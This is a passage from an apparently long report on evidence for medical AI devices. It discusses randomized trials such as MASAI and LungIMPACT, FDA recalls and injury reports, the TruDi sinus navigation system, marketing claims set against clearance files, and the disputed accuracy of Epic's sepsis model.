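The figure of three is less sensitive to this problem. MASAI's main outcome was the number of cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which may not count as a patient outcome under the census's definition. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be only about 2 percent of devices. Not every device needs an outcome trial, but there is a shortage of such trials for tools meant to change what happens to patients.

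### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI is the largest randomized trial of AI in cancer screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, Transpara version 1.7.0 first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of mammograms received each score.

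One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each mammogram scored 10. Radiologists were told to recall women in the top 1 percent for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to look at the mammogram before turning the marks on.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in January 2026, gives the final results, on cancers that appeared after screening. The table combines the two reports. The number of false alarms is the number of women recalled minus the number of cancers found.

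| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers while doing 44 percent fewer readings and raising seven more false alarms. The extra cancers were not mainly trivial. Fifty-three were invasive, mostly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were confined to the milk ducts, and about half of these were of the most aggressive grade.

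Interval cancers matter because they include the ones that screening missed, and they tend to be more dangerous. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20 percent higher, and they did, with a confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. This rules out a large increase but does not establish a decrease. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a news report based on material from the journal, says that AI reduced these diagnoses by 12 percent, but the difference was 11 women and could easily be due to chance.

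Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, which raises the figure whether or not it spares anybody a later diagnosis. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the number of interval cancers. If radiologists had found the same 338 cancers but interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8 to 78.4 percent.

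Counting both kinds, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers to begin with. Some of the 65 extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Later screening rounds could help separate the two explanations, because the control group should catch up if AI mostly brought diagnoses forward. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

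All the women in MASAI were Swedish, the mammography machines came from one manufacturer, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms. The reduction in workload also depends on the European practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. In the United States, usually only one does, so an American clinic would have no second reading to drop. The clinic can buy Transpara because the FDA has cleared it, but MASAI didn't measure how much the software improves one radiologist's reading.

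Many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial gives them evidence about as direct as a buyer of medical AI can get.

### An earlier generation of mammography software

American clinics once adopted mammography software before the large studies of it were done. The FDA granted premarket approval to the first computer-aided detection product for mammograms in 1998. In tests before sale, the software had marked many cancers that radiologists had overlooked. Medicare began paying extra for its use in the early 2000s, and by 2008 clinics were using it on about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

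*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) compared results before and after seven American clinics adopted computer-aided detection software. Specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent, which means 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, with no clear increase in cancers found.

A larger study by Lehman and colleagues (2015), *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, covered more than 600,000 mammograms that radiologists had read with or without the software. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with the software and 87.3 percent without it. Specificity was almost the same, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Neither study was randomized, so differences between clinics or radiologists may have hidden a small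 benefit, but probably not a large one.

The likely explanation is that the software marked many harmless spots for every cancer. Radiologists had to check the marks and could dismiss a correct one along with the false ones. Checking also took time. In one study reviewed in *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2024), radiologists spent an average of 118 seconds on a mammogram and another 23 seconds on the software's marks.

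Modern software is much more accurate, so its results won't necessarily repeat this history. But the old products had passed a stricter review than most AI devices face today, and they had seemed useful in tests on stored images. Those tests couldn't measure how thousands of radiologists would respond to the marks in ordinary clinics.

### Trials with no clear benefit

A recent British trial shows how a tool can work as intended without helping patients. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested qXR version 4.0, a CE-marked version of one of the products in the Sheffield lung cancer comparison. The trial, LungIMPACT, covered 93,326 chest X-rays ordered by family doctors at five groups of English hospitals. The software analyzed every X-ray, and on randomly chosen days it also alerted staff to abnormal ones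 so they could report those first.

| Median time from X-ray | Alerts on | Alerts off |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

Reports came 13 hours sooner, but patients didn't get CT scans any faster, and the small difference in time to diagnosis could be chance. Many of the CT scans were unrelated to the X-ray, which might have hidden an effect, but even among scans done within 14 days, the median time to CT was eight days in both groups.

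The hospitals may have had too little capacity to act on the earlier reports. In April 2025, patients in England waited a median of 15 days for a chest CT. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which did not use AI, staff read the X-ray immediately and sent patients with suspicious findings for a CT the same day. This cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported halfway results from LungIMPACT, in which the median time to CT was 27 days with the alerts and 32 without, a difference described as significant. A hospital that bought the alerts on that basis would have paid for a benefit that disappeared in the full trial. Radiologists could see qXR's marks on days with and without alerts, so the trial tested only the alerts and doesn't show that qXR is useless.

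Faster alerts can matter more when a patient is waiting for treatment. Sánchez describes a trial at four stroke centres in which software that detected blocked arteries, combined with a group messaging system, brought treatment forward by about 11 minutes. The trial wasn't designed to test whether patients recovered better. In one study that Wenderott and colleagues reviewed, software for head scans cut the average wait for outpatients from about 11 hours to just over one, but made no clear difference in the emergency department, where the wait was already short. Across the review, 22 of 33 studies reported that AI saved time, but when the researchers pooled 12 studies in three separate analyses, none of the analyses showed a significant effect.

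*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports another British trial, which gave AI stethoscopes to 96 family practices and compared them with 109 that carried on as usual. The stethoscopes' algorithms, all with regulatory approval, look for heart failure and two other heart conditions. After a year, the practices with the stethoscopes had diagnosed no more heart failure than the others, and many of their doctors had hardly used the tool.

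Doctors in those practices recorded 12,725 examinations with the device, fewer than two for every 100 registered patients. Some used it less over time because it added steps and connected poorly with patient records, according to Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries*. Patients examined with the device were nearly twice as likely to get a new heart failure diagnosis as other patients. This is weak evidence that the device works, because doctors presumably used it on patients they already suspected of having heart disease.

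An earlier trial of AI for heart tracings (ECGs) had a better result. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*, a review, reports that the trial involved 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients. With the software, doctors diagnosed a weakly pumping heart in 2.1 percent of patients, compared with 1.6 percent without it. Part of the reason for the better result may be that analyzing a recording a clinic already makes takes less effort from a doctor than adopting a new instrument.

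PROTEUS enrolled just over 2,300 patients with suspected coronary artery disease, according to Clinical Trials Arena. It was meant to show that doctors who used EchoGo Pro did at least about as well as doctors who didn't, but it failed to. It couldn't rule out that doctors using the software did worse by more than the trial's designers had considered acceptable. This doesn't prove that the software made doctors worse, and the software may have helped at hospitals that do few of the scans it analyzes.

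Software that clearly succeeds in a trial may still have a drawback that appears later. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8 percent of patients when software marked growths during colonoscopy, compared with 40.4 percent without it. At four Polish centres that introduced such software, the detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI later fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The doctors may have come to rely on the software, but the study only compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after, so a change in the patients could also explain the drop.

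### Trial evidence against a higher score

Given this record, a hospital may do better with an older product that has succeeded in a trial than with a newer one that has only a higher score. For example, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammograms in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*. Version 1.7, from the same series as the one in MASAI, had an AUC of 0.908. The newer version 2.1, which has FDA clearance and a CE mark, had an AUC of 0.928.

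The improvement was mainly in cancers that radiologists had already found. Version 2.1 gave the highest score, 10, to 689 of these 737 cancers, compared with 642 for version 1.7. Of the 200 interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, version 2.1 gave a 10 to 89 and version 1.7 to 90. A buyer could not tell from the AUC alone that, at this cutoff, the new version caught no more of the cancers that screening misses.

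The update could still help radiologists find more cancers. Under MASAI's rules, two radiologists read each mammogram that scores 10. Version 2.1 raised 58 of the cancers found at screening from a lower score to 10, and in 23 of those cases one of the two Norwegian radiologists had judged the mammogram normal. With version 1.7, a single radiologist would have read those 23 mammograms and might have missed the cancer. But version 2.1 also gave a score of 10 to 963 mammograms that had led to false alarms, compared with 774 for version 1.7, so radiologists might recall more healthy women.

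MASAI's results therefore probably apply in part to version 2.1, because it does the same job and ranks cancers at least as well on stored images. Nobody can tell from those images how radiologists would respond to the new scores, or whether interval cancers would rise or fall. The results apply less well to another company's product, even one with the same AUC, because it may miss different cancers and raise different false alarms.

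If every update required a new trial, hospitals would always be using outdated software. The MASAI trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026, more than a year after version 2.1 became available for clinical use. It is more practical to run the new version on the trial's stored mammograms, compare its scores for the 338 cancers found and the 82 missed, then track recalls and interval cancers once clinics start using it. An update needs a new trial if it changes how many radiologists read each mammogram or lets the software decide alone.

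Disappointing trial results may apply to other systems more often than good ones do. In LungIMPACT, qXR flagged an abnormality on the X-rays of about 90 percent of the patients who turned out to have lung cancer. A more accurate model could have flagged only a few more and wouldn't have shortened the queue for CT scans. Woznitza and colleagues therefore expect similar results from other chest X-ray software that hospitals use in this way.

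Trial evidence should not always decide which product a hospital chooses. If a hospital's own tests show that the older product misses many cancers on its machines, a Swedish trial is a poor reason to keep it. A newer product may also be the better choice if the trial tested a different use, or if neither product has been tested in a trial. Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, one of the researchers behind the census, told AuntMinnie that buyers should ask for a trial's registration number and main outcome, whether its patients resemble their own, and whom it excluded. Buyers should also ask which version the trial tested and what the company has changed since.

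## Recalls, injury reports and lawsuits

A clinical trial can find only the problems that arise at participating hospitals before it ends. When a problem appears later, the company may recall the device, a hospital may report the problem to the FDA, or a patient may sue. The resulting records cover the whole American market, but they are more useful for learning what went wrong than how often.

### What a recall is

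A company can recall a device by correcting it, without taking it off the market. When a company corrects or removes a device, the FDA opens a record, and it classifies the action as a recall if it finds a violation. For example, the maker of a collapsed-lung detector might discover that its software sometimes attaches a result to the wrong patient. If the company asks hospitals to switch off one function and sends them a corrected version, that can count as a recall even though no hospital returns the product.

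According to RecallCheck, a website that republishes recall data, the FDA sorts recalls into three classes. Class I covers faults with a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death. Class II covers faults whose harm would be temporary or reversible, or that are unlikely to cause serious harm. Class III covers faults that are unlikely to hurt anyone.

### Where injury reports come from

The FDA keeps reports of injuries and malfunctions in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers and health facilities must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

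Filing a report doesn't require proof that the device was at fault. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that they can't establish blame on their own. MAUDE also doesn't record how often doctors used each device, so nobody can calculate an injury rate from it.

Many errors never reach the database, as the FDA pointed out when it refused Harrison.ai's petition. A small number of reports is therefore weak evidence that a diagnostic tool is accurate.

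### How often companies recall AI devices

The most detailed count of recalls comes from Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. In November 2024 they checked 950 devices on the FDA's AI list against the agency's recall database. They linked 60 devices (6.3 percent) to 182 recalls, of which 108 were still unresolved. If one fault affected several devices, they counted it once for each device.

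| Cause given by the company | Recalls | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Error in diagnosis or measurement | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

The other two recalls presumably belong to a fifth category, changes made after the device went on sale.

Errors in diagnosis or measurement often aren't failures of the AI. The FDA's list includes whole MRI and ultrasound machines in which AI does only part of the work. Lin and colleagues, who studied 691 devices from an earlier version of the list, found 113 recalls of 40 devices and gave an example for each device. In one, lubricating grease caused false marks on head scans. In others, software flipped images, lost scans or opened another patient's scan during a comparison. Lin and colleagues attributed 85 of the recalls (75 percent) to software, but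 only one of the 40 examples plainly describes software with low sensitivity.

A few devices also account for a large share of the recalls. Five of the 40 had 61 between them, and one, apparently a radiotherapy system, had 27.

Of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues counted, 79 (43 percent) came within a year of clearance, about double the share reported for 510(k) devices in general. This figure is the share of recalls that came early, but Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) presents it as double the recall rate. Lin and colleagues report that AI devices have a lower recall rate than other 510(k) devices, but that isn't very reassuring because the other devices include implants and surgical tools, which can fail in ways that software can't.

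Early recalls make up a large share partly because many devices on the list are new. A device cleared in early 2024, for example, could only have had an early recall by November of that year. Lee and colleagues also estimated the risk of recall in a way that allows for this, and it was still highest in the first year. About 3.4 percent of devices had a recall in their first year, another 3.1 percent in the next two years and 1.7 percent in the two after that. Tests before sale evidently miss some faults that appear soon after hospitals start using the device.

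### Missing validation and publicly traded makers

Devices without a reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, with an odds ratio of 2.8 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if companies recalled 4 percent of devices with a reported validation, they would recall about 10 percent of similar devices without one. Devices from publicly traded companies were also more likely to be recalled, with an odds ratio of 5.9 (2.4 to 14.6). If other companies recalled 2 percent of their devices, publicly traded companies would recall about 11 percent of similar devices. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls and almost 99 percent of the recalled units.

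Lee and colleagues suggest that 510(k) review may overlook early failures and that investors may push public companies to launch too soon. Both are possible, but the type of device could explain much of the pattern. Large public companies make many of the scanners on the list. A scanner has far more parts that can fail than a program that reads X-rays, and adding a small AI feature to a scanner may not require a clinical study. The researchers adjusted for medical specialty and year of clearance, but adjusting for specialty doesn't separate scanners from software such as a collapsed-lung detector, because both count as radiology.

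Public companies may also have more customers to notice a fault and more staff to investigate it. The researchers relied on the FDA's public summaries to judge whether devices had been validated, and those summaries leave out some of the testing. A comparison that covered only stand-alone software and adjusted for the number of installations would better test whether clinical studies prevent recalls.

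### What the injury reports contain

Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse event reports for 36 of the 691 devices they studied. The reports covered 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Companies had recalled 14 of the 36 devices (39 percent), compared with 4 percent of the devices without a report, so recalls and adverse event reports tend to involve the same products.

Reuters searched more recent records and found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them (8 percent) mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. The share involving an AI fault could be higher, because a nurse who sees a wrong reading may not know whether a sensor or a model produced it, or lower, because a software problem may have nothing to do with AI.

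One report alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyzes fetal ultrasound images, was labelling body parts wrongly. The report didn't mention harm to a patient, and the software's owner, Samsung Medison, told Reuters that it did not indicate a safety issue. At least 16 other reports said that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed an abnormal rhythm or pause in only one case, and that some of the others involved the display of data. It didn't fully explain each case, so outsiders can't check that conclusion.

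### The TruDi sinus surgery system

The best-known injury reports concern TruDi, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, launched the system in 2018 and added machine learning in September 2021. According to Reuters, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in the roughly three years before that change. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

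The reports from late 2021 to November 2025 describe injuries to at least 10 patients. In most of these cases, TruDi allegedly gave the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. In one, fluid from around the brain leaked from the patient's nose, and in another the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain.

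Both stroke patients sued in Texas. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, had operated on Erin Ralph in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Fernihough alleges in her suit that Acclarent wanted AI as a marketing tool, aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology, and went ahead although the surgeon had warned of unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify the allegations or establish whether he gave the warning.

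Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi. An FDA file from 2020 does list a different Johnson & Johnson company as the physical manufacturer. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the injuries and TruDi or its AI. Both suits were ongoing in February 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on the allegations since.

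### What the AI in TruDi does

Most of the alleged errors concern the instrument's position. As far as the public documents show, TruDi finds this position without AI. Innolitics has a copy of the FDA's file on version 3, which was cleared in July 2023. A pad creates a magnetic field, which produces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip. The software uses this current to calculate the tip's position and shows it on a scan made before the operation. A tracker on the patient's forehead corrects for head movement.

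The AI package has two functions, which Acclarent (2021) described at launch. One labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the CT scan, so that the system can warn the surgeon when an instrument comes close to them. The other plots the shortest path that reaches a target without crossing bone.

If a sensor is badly calibrated, TruDi can show an instrument in the wrong place even when every label is correct. But the AI could still contribute to an injury, either by drawing the edge of a structure wrongly, so that the warning comes too late, or by leading a surgeon to trust the planned path and pay less attention to other signs. Adding the software could also have disturbed a part of the system that worked before.

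TruDi's calibration faults began before AI was added to it. The table lists five recalls of the system or its accessories. The details come from the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) and from copies of other FDA records in RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction Instruments* (2021), RegDataLab (2020), RegDataLab (2024) and RegDataLab (2025).

| Start of recall | Units | Problem |
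|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 14 | Suction instruments with calibration faults |
| November 2021 | 1,543 | Suction instruments with calibration faults |
| September 2023 | 141 | Software showed the tip of a curette, a scraping tool, in the wrong place |
| July 2024 | 265 | Suction instruments with calibration faults |
| October 2025 | 1,198 | Some adapters could make the system less accurate when used with certain patient trackers |

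The November 2021 recall started six weeks after the AI launch. Consumer Recalls USA's *Acclarent, Inc. recalls TruDi NAV Suction Instruments* (2021) lists possible harms that include damage to the carotid artery and leaking brain fluid. Injuries of both kinds later appeared in the reports. Anyone who simply compared injury counts before and after September 2021 would attribute to the AI any injuries that the recalled instruments caused. No public information shows whether the injured patients' surgeons used those instruments.

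The 2023 recall is the one most clearly linked to software. The FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change", and Acclarent told hospitals to stop using the curette with TruDi until they had installed corrected software. The record contains nothing about AI. Since the fault affected one type of instrument, it looks more like an error in the software's data on that instrument than a mistake in labelling anatomy. The fault doesn't obviously explain the two strokes, because both patients were having their sinuses widened with a balloon.

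### What would show that AI was the cause

Reports rose from eight to at least 100, but the change in the rate per operation depends on how often surgeons used TruDi. Suppose they used it 2,000 times a year before the AI was added and 20,000 times a year afterwards. Eight reports in three years and 100 in four would then both be about 1.3 per 1,000 operations. If use had only doubled, to 4,000 a year, the rate would have risen almost fivefold. Neither Acclarent nor Integra seems to have published the actual number of operations.

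Surgeons may also have begun using the system for different operations. Acclarent's earlier navigation system was for sinus procedures, according to Innolitics' copy of the FDA's file on version 2. The January 2020 clearance of version 2 added surgery at the base of the skull, where a small error can do more damage. If surgeons took up this use gradually, injuries could have risen after 2021 even if the system's accuracy did not change.

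Reporting can also increase when people learn of a problem. Recall notices include requests for hospitals to report further trouble, and lawsuits attract attention. In an advertisement titled *Dangerous Medical Device Recall*, the law firm Morgan & Morgan invites TruDi patients to come forward, but the advertisement refers to October 2025, so it appeared too late to explain most of the reports. More reporting of minor faults would not by itself explain the rise in reported injuries from one to at least 10, but more operations, or riskier ones, could.

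To find the cause of a single injury, investigators would need to know which version of the software was running, whether the AI functions were on, and what the screen showed. They could compare the displayed position with the actual injury on a later scan, then replay the recorded data with the AI off. If the instrument still appeared in the wrong place, the AI could not have caused that error. If the position was right but the software had labelled the anatomy wrongly or given no warning, the AI would be much more likely to be the cause.

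Researchers would need injury rates for similar operations with and without the AI to determine whether it raised the overall risk, ideally from hospitals that updated their systems at different times. Reports about rival navigation systems over the same years would help distinguish a problem with TruDi from a general rise in reporting. Outsiders can do little of this now. A court order restricts access to the material filed in support of Fernihough's claims, and the FDA unit that specialized in testing medical AI has lost about 15 of its 40 scientists, according to Reuters.

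### When adding AI is the risky update

Whatever caused the injuries, TruDi shows that newer technology is not always better for patients. Surgeons could already navigate with it before 2021. A hospital that kept the old version would have gone without the labels and planned paths, but avoided any new faults that came with them. The 2023 recall shows that a software change can create a dangerous error in a working device, whether or not the change involves AI.

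Public files suggest Acclarent may have added the AI without a new 510(k), which companies can do for changes they judge insignificant. The 2023 recall record links the software then in use to the January 2020 clearance, which predates the AI launch. Version 3's file also names that clearance as its predicate and lists "segmentation manual editing" and a 3D view of the path among the software enhancements. This isn't conclusive, because another clearance may exist that neither document cites.

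The FDA cleared version 3 four weeks after receiving the file, based on laboratory tests and no clinical data. Version 3's average error in simulated operations was 1.2 millimetres, compared with 1.1 for version 2 and 0.63 for the navigation system that was version 2's main predicate. All three are within the 2 millimetres allowed by the specification for versions 2 and 3. Most of the loss of accuracy came with version 2, before the AI was added. Accuracy can decline gradually in this way along a chain of predicates, although the tests compared here may not have been identical.

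### Why the records can't show that a research model would be safer

A research model that no hospital uses has no recalls or injury reports, however many mistakes it would make in use, so its record can't be compared with that of a product in thousands of hospitals. Many recalls also concern batteries, displays and the transfer of data between systems. A company that turned the research model into a product would need these too, and they could fail in the same way.

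Testing a research model on a product's known failures would not be a fair comparison either, because it leaves out the cases that the product got right. Suppose a cleared detector catches 900 of 1,000 collapsed lungs. A research model might find 60 of the 100 that the detector missed, but only 820 of the 900 that the detector caught. It would find 880 in total, 20 fewer than the detector, yet it would look like a clear improvement if it were tested only on the 100 failures.

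Injury reports would be more useful if hospitals kept the image, the software version and the output for every patient, including those for whom nothing went wrong. Researchers could then run a newer model on the same cases and count both models' errors. For TruDi they would also need the tracking data from each operation, since a better model for labelling CT scans would not correct a badly calibrated instrument.

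## Marketing claims and measured performance

Hospitals often hear about a product first from the company that sells it, long before any recall or injury report exists. Suppose the FDA has cleared a detector that moves X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung up the radiologist's list. Its maker could mislead buyers in three ways:

- It could advertise an unauthorized use, for example by saying that the detector rules out a collapsed lung.
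- It could advertise AI when the public clearance file doesn't mention any.
- It could say that the detector catches 95 percent of collapsed lungs when independent researchers find that it catches 80.

A company can do any one of these without the others. It may advertise an unauthorized use with accurate figures, or exaggerate a product's accuracy while describing its use correctly.

### Uses the FDA has not authorized

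American doctors may use a device for a purpose the FDA hasn't authorized, but the company that sells it may not promote that use. A company that does can face fraud penalties under the False Claims Act, according to *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion* (2024).

FDA warning letters to device makers often cite claims that go beyond the authorized labeling, BioWorld reports. In a February 2025 warning letter, for example, the FDA told Exer Labs, whose software uses AI to analyze how people move, that it was marketing the product for diagnosis without the necessary clearance. In a July letter, it told WHOOP, which makes fitness trackers, that a feature estimating blood pressure was a medical device and needed authorization. WHOOP argued that the feature was for wellness. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance so that some wearables can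 estimate blood pressure without review if their makers sell them only for wellness. The legal status of such a claim can therefore change without new measurements of the product's performance.

The number of warning letters doesn't show how common violations are, because a small number could mean that few companies break the rule or that the FDA rarely checks. Nigam Shah of Stanford University and his colleagues suspect that the FDA checks too little. In *Study*, a RAPS news report, Craven (2023) quotes their view that the agency struggles to police marketing even for drugs. They worry that companies will learn that misleading claims carry no penalty.

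It can also be hard to tell what the authorized use is. *How AI should be used in radiology*, a review of 139 intended use statements for commercial products under European rules, found disclaimers in 56 of them. In 13 cases, the disclaimer contradicted the claim. For example, some statements described a product as an aid to diagnosis or triage but also as "not for diagnostic use". A company could quote different parts of such a statement to customers and regulators.

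### AI that the clearance file does not mention

The best-known review of marketing for AI devices is *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023). It covers 119 devices that the FDA cleared from November 2021 to March 2022 and that had substantial software, whether or not they were on the FDA's AI list. It compares each device's public summary with its advertising.

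| Category | What the summary and advertising contained | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent, with AI | The summary mentioned AI or a proprietary diagnostic algorithm, and the advertising matched | 44 (37.0%) |
| Consistent, without AI | Neither mentioned AI | 52 (43.7%) |
| Contentious | The advertising hinted at AI, with words such as "smart", but the summary didn't mention it | 8 (6.7%) |
| Discrepant | The advertising claimed AI, but the summary didn't mention it | 15 (12.6%) |

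In all, 96 devices (80.7 percent) were consistent. The abstract also gives 84 percent, which counts each contentious device as half consistent.

NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system that measures blood flow in the brain, was one of the discrepant devices. Its advertising promised "cutting-edge AI and advanced robotics", but its summary mentioned an algorithm and not AI, and the device wasn't on the FDA's list. vMap, a heart-mapping system, was a contentious example. Its maker called it smart and referred to proprietary computer modelling.

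More than half of the consistent devices got that label because neither the marketing nor the clearance summary mentioned AI. One was NightOwl, a wearable that records signs of sleep apnoea. A buyer who sees AI advertised will care more about the 59 devices whose makers clearly claimed to use it, assuming that all 44 in the first row made that claim. The clearance summaries for 15 of those 59, about one in four, did not mention AI.

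The two problem categories overlap. Clark and colleagues list "predictive analytics" as an example of wording for both, so another team might have put some devices in the other category. They also found summaries for only 1,100 of the 3,500 records they screened, and many companies showed their marketing material only to people who asked for a demonstration.

A mismatch between a device's marketing and its 510(k) summary over AI may not break any rule. BioWorld points out that FDA regulations don't require marketing materials to disclose AI. The rules for 510(k) summaries don't specifically require it either. The FDA's AI list is no better for checking marketing claims, because the agency compiles it largely from those summaries.

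Some of the 15 advertisements may therefore have been true. A device may have contained AI that the company left out of its summary, or the company may have added AI after clearance, as Acclarent may have done with TruDi. In other cases, marketing staff may have used "AI" to describe ordinary software. Yindalon Aphinyanaphongs, one of the researchers, told AuntMinnie that some companies exaggerate what the FDA has cleared. In its article *Marketing, regulatory summaries may differ with AI tech*, he suggested that the people who write the advertising may not talk to those who write the FDA file, or that companies want to impress investors.

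Clark and colleagues compared what each device's summary and advertising said about AI, so their review didn't measure exaggerated accuracy. MammoScreen, which looks for breast cancer, counted as consistent because its summary and its advertising both said that it used AI. It would have done so even if the advertising had claimed twice its measured sensitivity. The coding also didn't cover unauthorized uses. The advertisement for NovaGuide 2 said that it captures data "to identify brain illnesses", while the summary described measuring and displaying blood flow. That difference could matter more to a patient than the missing word "AI", but it didn't affect the classification.

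The review is also old. The FDA has authorized hundreds of AI devices since March 2022, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison for them. One obstacle for Clark and colleagues was that they couldn't search the summaries by keyword. Kavishwar and Lotter report that the FDA still publishes the summaries as non-searchable PDFs, but their search engine and the language-model coding described earlier would make a repeat much easier.

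### The Epic sepsis model

The most thoroughly documented dispute over accuracy concerns Epic Systems' model for predicting sepsis, which the FDA never cleared. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and is often fatal. Epic sells the record software that many American hospitals use, and hundreds of those hospitals have switched on the model. The first version, released in 2018, gave each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic developed it on data from three health care organizations and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

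In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert cutoff of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis, or 67 percent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent of the total. About 12 percent of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case.

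Epic disputed the results. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low cutoff, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. In a longer version of the reply, quoted by TechTarget, Epic said the model could identify patients up to four hours before clinicians did.

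The point about the cutoff is weak. A higher cutoff would have reduced the false alarms, but the model already missed 67 percent of cases and would then have missed more. A different cutoff also couldn't have raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.76. The 183 patients who had sepsis and hadn't received antibiotics promptly are a better argument, but with 6,971 alerts, staff would have had to look at about 38 patients to find each of them.

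### How one model can have several AUCs

Epic's figure was not necessarily false. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. He explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

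Timing matters because the first version used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics, the model's score jumps at 10:15, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at noon. The model would be credited with predicting sepsis almost two hours early, even though the doctor already suspected it before the score rose.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing of the scores matters, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, higher than anything Epic had reported. It was 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also left out scores from after staff had begun tests or treatment.

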